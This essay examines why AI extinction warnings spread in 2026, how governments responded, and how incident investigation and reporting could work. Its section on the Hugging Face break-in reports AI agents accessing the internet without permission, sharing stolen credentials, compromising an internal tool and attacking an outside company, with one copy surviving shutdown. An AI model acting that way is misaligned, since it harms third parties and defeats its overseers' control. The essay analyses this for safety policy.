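Others pointed to the technology or to an incident. Hinton had changed his mind about how soon general AI would come. When Anthropic endorsed the July letter, it cited its own research on self-improving AI. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". This puzzled Alexander, because Altman had read the arguments that predicted such things. An EA Forum writer describes the same experience in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer had found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but had done little about them and remained sceptical, deep down, until the break-in. Both could already discuss the arguments without much embarrassment, but the incident made a familiar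 possibility feel real, much as ChatGPT had for Elmore.

The timing also suggests that the technology mattered. A cascade that ran on its own should have spread fairly steadily, but the statements came in two clusters, the first in the months after ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the second after the advances and incidents of 2026. The break-in cannot fully explain the second cluster, because on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI development, and the July letter is about automated research, not escapes.

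The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Better models gave many researchers a reason to worry at about the same time, and those who had already spoken out made it easier for others to do the same. We cannot tell how much each contributed. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with helping bring about the July letter but says we'll never know whether it would have happened without him.

### Why the September warning spread

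Coxon was much less senior than several people who had resigned with similar warnings. Lichtenberg compares how many views their posts received:

| Date | Who resigned | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

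Sharma's warning should have reached more people than Leike's if each warning had simply prepared the public for the next. Views on X also depend on its algorithm and on who shares a post. But a hundredfold increase between February and September needs some explanation, and the speaker's standing can't account for it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and AI's advances in mathematics had dried the ground by September. He also thinks Coxon had help. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready before the post went up, and Lambert suspects Coxon asked safety groups to share it. Lambert regards this as normal practice and says nobody expected the result.

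Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres. Opposition to building them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of respondents in two polls opposed one in their area. People angry about electricity bills were perhaps ready to hear that the companies responsible were also endangering their lives, in which case concern about one problem with AI spread to another.

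Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, that the episode was an availability cascade. That fits the public better than the researchers. In a 2016 survey that Grace helped run, the median machine learning researcher already gave about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so many researchers were revealing a concern they already had. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, much of the public was hearing for the first time that researchers estimated the odds of extinction at all.

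Repetition can also make the experts' agreement seem more independent than it is. Two days after Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10%, several outlets reported that Hinton thought 10% "not unreasonable". Hinton had given estimates of 10–20% before, so he was not merely copying Hubinger. But these are personal judgements by people who have read the same arguments, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. Lambert considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He thinks people inside the leading laboratories reinforce one another's views until they lose touch with everyone else.

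### The charge of marketing

Critics have said since at least 2023 that such warnings advertise AI products. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories of the extinction statement to people shouting "hold me back!" Dylan Baker, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it distracted regulators from harms that AI was already causing, such as exploited labour and stolen data.

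The companies had even more to gain in September 2026. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many commentators took Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Critics also repeated Sacks's August charge of regulatory capture. The computer scientist Cal Newport was angry because, if Anthropic's own staff believed what Hubinger wrote, the company was making a threat, as the title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* suggests.

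Coxon's case counts against the marketing theory. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he could not profit from a rise in their price. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of recklessness too. Marketing also cannot explain where the worry came from, because people were writing about it long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when they were mostly ridiculed for it.

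It may help explain why companies allow employees to speak so freely. Alexander thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the July letter and used safety groups as a front. A company can benefit from a warning that its employees sincerely believe, so evidence of their sincerity does not show whether the company's interests shaped the wording. Speakers do tend to soften their wording as they gain positions to protect. Readers of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* disagreed about whether he was right to moderate his tone because he was becoming a director.

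### What governments did

The statements of 2023 came shortly before the first serious government action on the most advanced AI. In June, about a week after the extinction statement, Britain announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on what companies could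 build.

Both governments had begun to act on AI before 30 May. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, and Biden's staff had published AI principles in 2022. The statement probably helped to widen their attention from familiar problems such as discrimination to possible catastrophe. But ChatGPT had already put AI on the agenda everywhere, and it is hard to separate the experts' effect from that of ChatGPT itself.

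The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, the main American rule addressing these warnings, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Hinton, the best-known advocate of the warnings, had won the Nobel Prize in Physics three months earlier, so his standing was at its highest when the order was repealed. Respect among scientists does not automatically bring a political party's support, and a new president can revoke an earlier president's executive order.

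The institutions have lasted longer, as Downs would have expected. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both institutes still exist under new names. Christiano worked at the American one under the Biden and Trump administrations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The institutes test models and advise governments, but the American one cannot order a company to stop anything.

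Politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation faster than they had to any earlier one. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who generally opposes regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain urged a treaty on superintelligence. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Congress also had Amodei's plan and the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, but none of these proposals had become law by early December.

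The bill goes much further than the July signatories, who asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary. One of them, OpenAI's Dean Ball, said he did not know whether it ever would. The signatures show that it had become acceptable for senior people in the industry to discuss a slowdown, but they are not evidence of support for a ban.

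## What attention to a single incident leaves out

Most of the inquiries into the July 2026 break-in concern what one company and its models did over one summer. Critics of learning from disasters this way say that people blame whoever or whatever was closest to the harm, and that legislators write rules against the last event, which may not resemble the next one. They also say that some harms build up slowly, so there is never an incident to investigate.

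### Blame for the nearest person or machine

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some technologies. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee. The systems are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in, so small faults can combine into a disaster. The last person to touch the controls may look responsible even if someone else might have done no better.

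Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the accident step by step. Workers fixing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Other valves that should have let in more water had been closed since a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They decided there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

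Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish calls operators in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

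The Uber crash of 2018 follows the same pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the employee supervising the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point out that Uber's engineers had turned off the car's emergency braking. They feared that sudden stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The supervisor had been watching a phone and deserved some of the blame, but blaming only the supervisor leaves out the company's decisions, which were much of the cause.

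In the Hugging Face case, critics think the blame has fallen on the machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Nguyen and colleagues object that words like "misaligned" and "rogue" make management's decisions look like the independent acts of a machine. They use the company's own disclosures to show how many chances its staff had to stop:

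- **26 May:** A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody shut anything down.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal tool into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including stolen credentials. Staff advised that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** Another alert revealed that the tool had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI fixed part of the problem and resumed the tests two days later.
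- **10–13 July:** About 700 of the agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI has conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. Competition may explain that answer. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

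The word "misaligned" is still useful because nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, and engineers need to know why they did it. Blaming "the system" can also excuse managers. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

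Perrow's theory fits the break-in less well than Nguyen and colleagues' account does. A tightly coupled system leaves no time to intervene, but OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first warning sign and the break-in.

### Rules for the last event

After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The danger from pilots themselves predated the doors. American investigators attributed a 1999 EgyptAir crash to a co-pilot's actions, although Egypt disputed this. But hijackers were the more recent and more frightening threat when the doors were fitted. The doors may well have prevented more deaths than they caused, so they were not necessarily a mistake, but they illustrate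 Perrow's warning that a new safety device can create new ways for a system to fail.

A bill in Congress may have a similar weakness. Two members introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The sponsors may have drafted it earlier, as with other bills that week. The bill suits a story about an escaped machine, but in June OpenAI's staff could apparently have stopped the test and chose not to. Their ability to shut the models down was also imperfect, since the company found a copy still running on 29 July. A rule about who must stop a test, and after what warning, would address more of what went wrong.

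The evidence for this complaint consists mostly of examples like these, which people remember because a rule failed. But some rules written after one disaster help with a very different one. After the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges adopted market-wide "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage. Because the breakers depend on the size of the fall, not its cause, they also halted trading four times in March 2020, when the cause was a pandemic. A fair way to test the complaint would be to list the rules that followed past disasters and count how many later accidents each one covered.

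### Harms without an incident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which AI behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structural risk, which arises from incentives, competition or institutions rather than from one faulty machine or bad actor.

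To tell accidents from structural harms, they ask what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. The harm was an accident if a more careful engineer would have prevented it, and structural if the danger would have been much the same whoever was in charge. They compare structural harm to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

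Some historians think Europe's railways helped turn a crisis into the First World War, although they worked exactly as intended. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. AI could have a similar effect by making it easier to find an enemy's missile submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then strike first in a crisis. This could happen without either side using AI in the fighting, so people might not recognise that AI had contributed to the war.

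Competition can also push people to take risks with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. An adversary could reason the same way, and both might end up with weapons that neither wanted.

Later writers have applied this kind of reasoning to the loss of human influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do more of what people now do, that need will shrink. Even if each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, people could end up with little control over the economy, culture or the state. The philosopher Atoosa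 Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

These arguments are hard to test because no society has gone through such a change, and voters might notice and resist it. But if they are right, there may never be a visible incident, and people who wait for one will act too late.

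Some slow harms are already measurable. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Many of them might have been ill anyway, so the number alone does not show that the chatbot harmed them. To find out, officials would need to know how common such crises are among similar people who don't use it, and whether the number is rising. A single lawsuit over a death cannot provide that information. Regular checks could, but Kamarck found that Congress neglects these "police patrols".

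### Whether one danger crowds out another

Other critics share Dylan Baker's view that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

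Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

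The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the *P* value, adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers usually treat an effect as statistically significant if this is below 0.05.

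| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
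| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction theory predicts. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this fall. It may have been due to chance, or the results may differ because half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American. In every group in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

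The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation. They don't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage. They are also weak evidence about legislatures, because a survey participant can rate every danger a ten, but a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on discrimination. Baumgartner and his colleagues base their theory of policy change on this scarcity of attention.

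Attention to one danger can also help with another, for example if a committee hires experts who understand both. California enacted its laws on AI auditors and on child safety audits within a day of each other, but both bills had been moving through the legislature for some time, so they are weak evidence about whether the July break-in drew attention away from other harms. A better test would be to compare the hours that committees spent on each kind of harm after July with the trend before it.

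Attention to immediate harms may also crowd out catastrophic risks, the opposite of what critics fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. If legislators follow their voters, a child's death may push catastrophic risks off the agenda more easily than the reverse.

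### What a good investigation can find

We know about the disabled emergency braking in Uber's car because investigators looked beyond the person behind the wheel. An incident can therefore expose structural causes if someone has the power and the motive to look for them. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report in November 2019 also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight of testing. It identified a technical fault in the software, which did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

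Aviation has the most developed system of this kind. Under international rules, the only purpose of an official air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. Many use the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which Lupo describes the defences as slices with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. One hole might be a pilot's mistake, and others might be fatigue, a badly matched crew or too few air traffic controllers. An investigator who expects a hole in every slice is less likely to stop looking after finding the pilot's mistake.

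In 2009 an Air France flight from Brazil crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had then stalled the plane without realising it. They recommended better training in flying by hand at high altitude, because automation had left pilots with little practice. Elish uses the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. Even a thorough investigation may therefore not change whom the public blames.

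Aviation also offers a way to learn from accidents without assigning blame while keeping the accountability that Nguyen and colleagues want. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the safety board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide information from the board. Courts and prosecutors work separately from the board.

For AI, only the second half of this arrangement exists. The FTC and the state attorneys general enforce the law, so they look for violations. Two nonprofit groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a detailed report on the break-in, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. An official board would need the legal power to demand documents and a mandate to examine deadlines as well as software.

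Such a board could discover that a company cut corners to keep up with its competitors, but it could not remove the competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think a government can do this within its own borders by imposing the same rules on every company. It is harder between countries because no authority above them can write the rules.

### Reports of small events

Investigators study one event closely, while routine reporting gathers many events that may be too small to attract attention individually. Public databases of AI incidents already try to collect such events. Lupo examined three of these databases, the largest with 2,052 reports, and found that all relied on media coverage. They therefore overrepresent the dramatic events that the media prefer to cover and miss whatever companies keep to themselves.

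Compulsory reporting could fill some of the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. An incident counts as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
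- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under California's SB 53, developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The only type of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

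Gomez and colleagues think both laws, as they stood in April 2026, would miss important events. A company that discovers a thief has copied its model's weights may have no way of knowing what the thief does with them. If it only has to report confirmed harm, the report may come too late. The laws also treat each incident separately. Thousands of unconnected users made sexual images with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and no single image would have counted as a national emergency. Some terms are hard to apply quickly, since an engineer can't easily tell whether a malfunction has breached fundamental rights.

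Near misses are the largest gap, because no binding AI law requires companies to report them. Aviation does better, partly because pilots can report safely. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Nguyen and colleagues say that OpenAI, by contrast, fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may have made other employees less willing to speak up.

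Reporting can miss harms even when companies cooperate. Russian intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news, and Gomez and colleagues say that no developer's systems showed any sign of the campaign. Journalists and intelligence agencies uncovered it. Reports about individual systems would also reveal little about a gradual loss of human influence, which might happen even if every system worked as intended.

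### Triggers agreed beforehand

Grace's point that people have to build alarms raises the question of what an alarm for AI would look like. Gomez and colleagues offer one of the most detailed answers. Their proposal is for deciding when an incident in one country should lead to an international response. An official would work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, the official discards it, but uncertain cases stay in while someone looks for more evidence.
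2. Is the AI system within the scope of the rules? The proposal itself excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? These are that AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed their containment, or that a developer cannot confirm its ability to correct a system or shut it down. Any of them triggers an immediate international response, before anyone has confirmed harm.
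4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If so, the official adds up the harm from related incidents.
5. Has the harm reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop the incident from spreading?
7. Has it done irreversible harm that will affect other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger to others?

A yes to any of criteria 5 to 7 also leads to an international response. A yes to the last criterion leads to an alert, which gives other countries information or support. All other cases need no action.

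The three immediate triggers resemble a World Health Organization rule that requires a country to report even a single case of smallpox or wild polio, however mild it seems. Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real cases. Five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action. One of the discarded cases involved a user who had violent conversations with ChatGPT and later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI had allegedly not told the authorities, but the case failed the first criterion because the AI had not caused the attack. The proposal may therefore overlook some of the management decisions that worry Nguyen and colleagues.

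Someone also has to say that a trigger has been met, and that person may have reasons not to. OpenAI had promised in its published safety policies to pause development if its models reached a level of danger it called "critical". Fortune's *AI safety experts say* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, several experts said the models appeared to have reached that level. The decision was OpenAI's to make. It began a partial pause four weeks after its disclosure, and by November it had written new rules. Companies should revise their rules after a failure, but a company that can revise them at any time can also redefine a trigger once it has been met.

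International bodies can hesitate too. Countries reported Ebola cases to the World Health Organization from March 2014, but the organization did not declare an international emergency until August, when more than 900 people had died. Chatham House recommends preparing response tools for an AI crisis in advance, but acknowledges that using them would still depend on political will at the time.

Stock market circuit breakers avoid most of this difficulty. Everyone can see the price, the threshold is a number, and trading stops automatically. "Loss of control" is much harder to measure. On 24 July, OpenAI had shut down its research models but had not yet found the last running copy. Gomez and colleagues' trigger could have applied that day, but the company could have answered that it was able to shut down every copy it knew about. Inspectors with their own access to the company's systems could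 have checked that answer.
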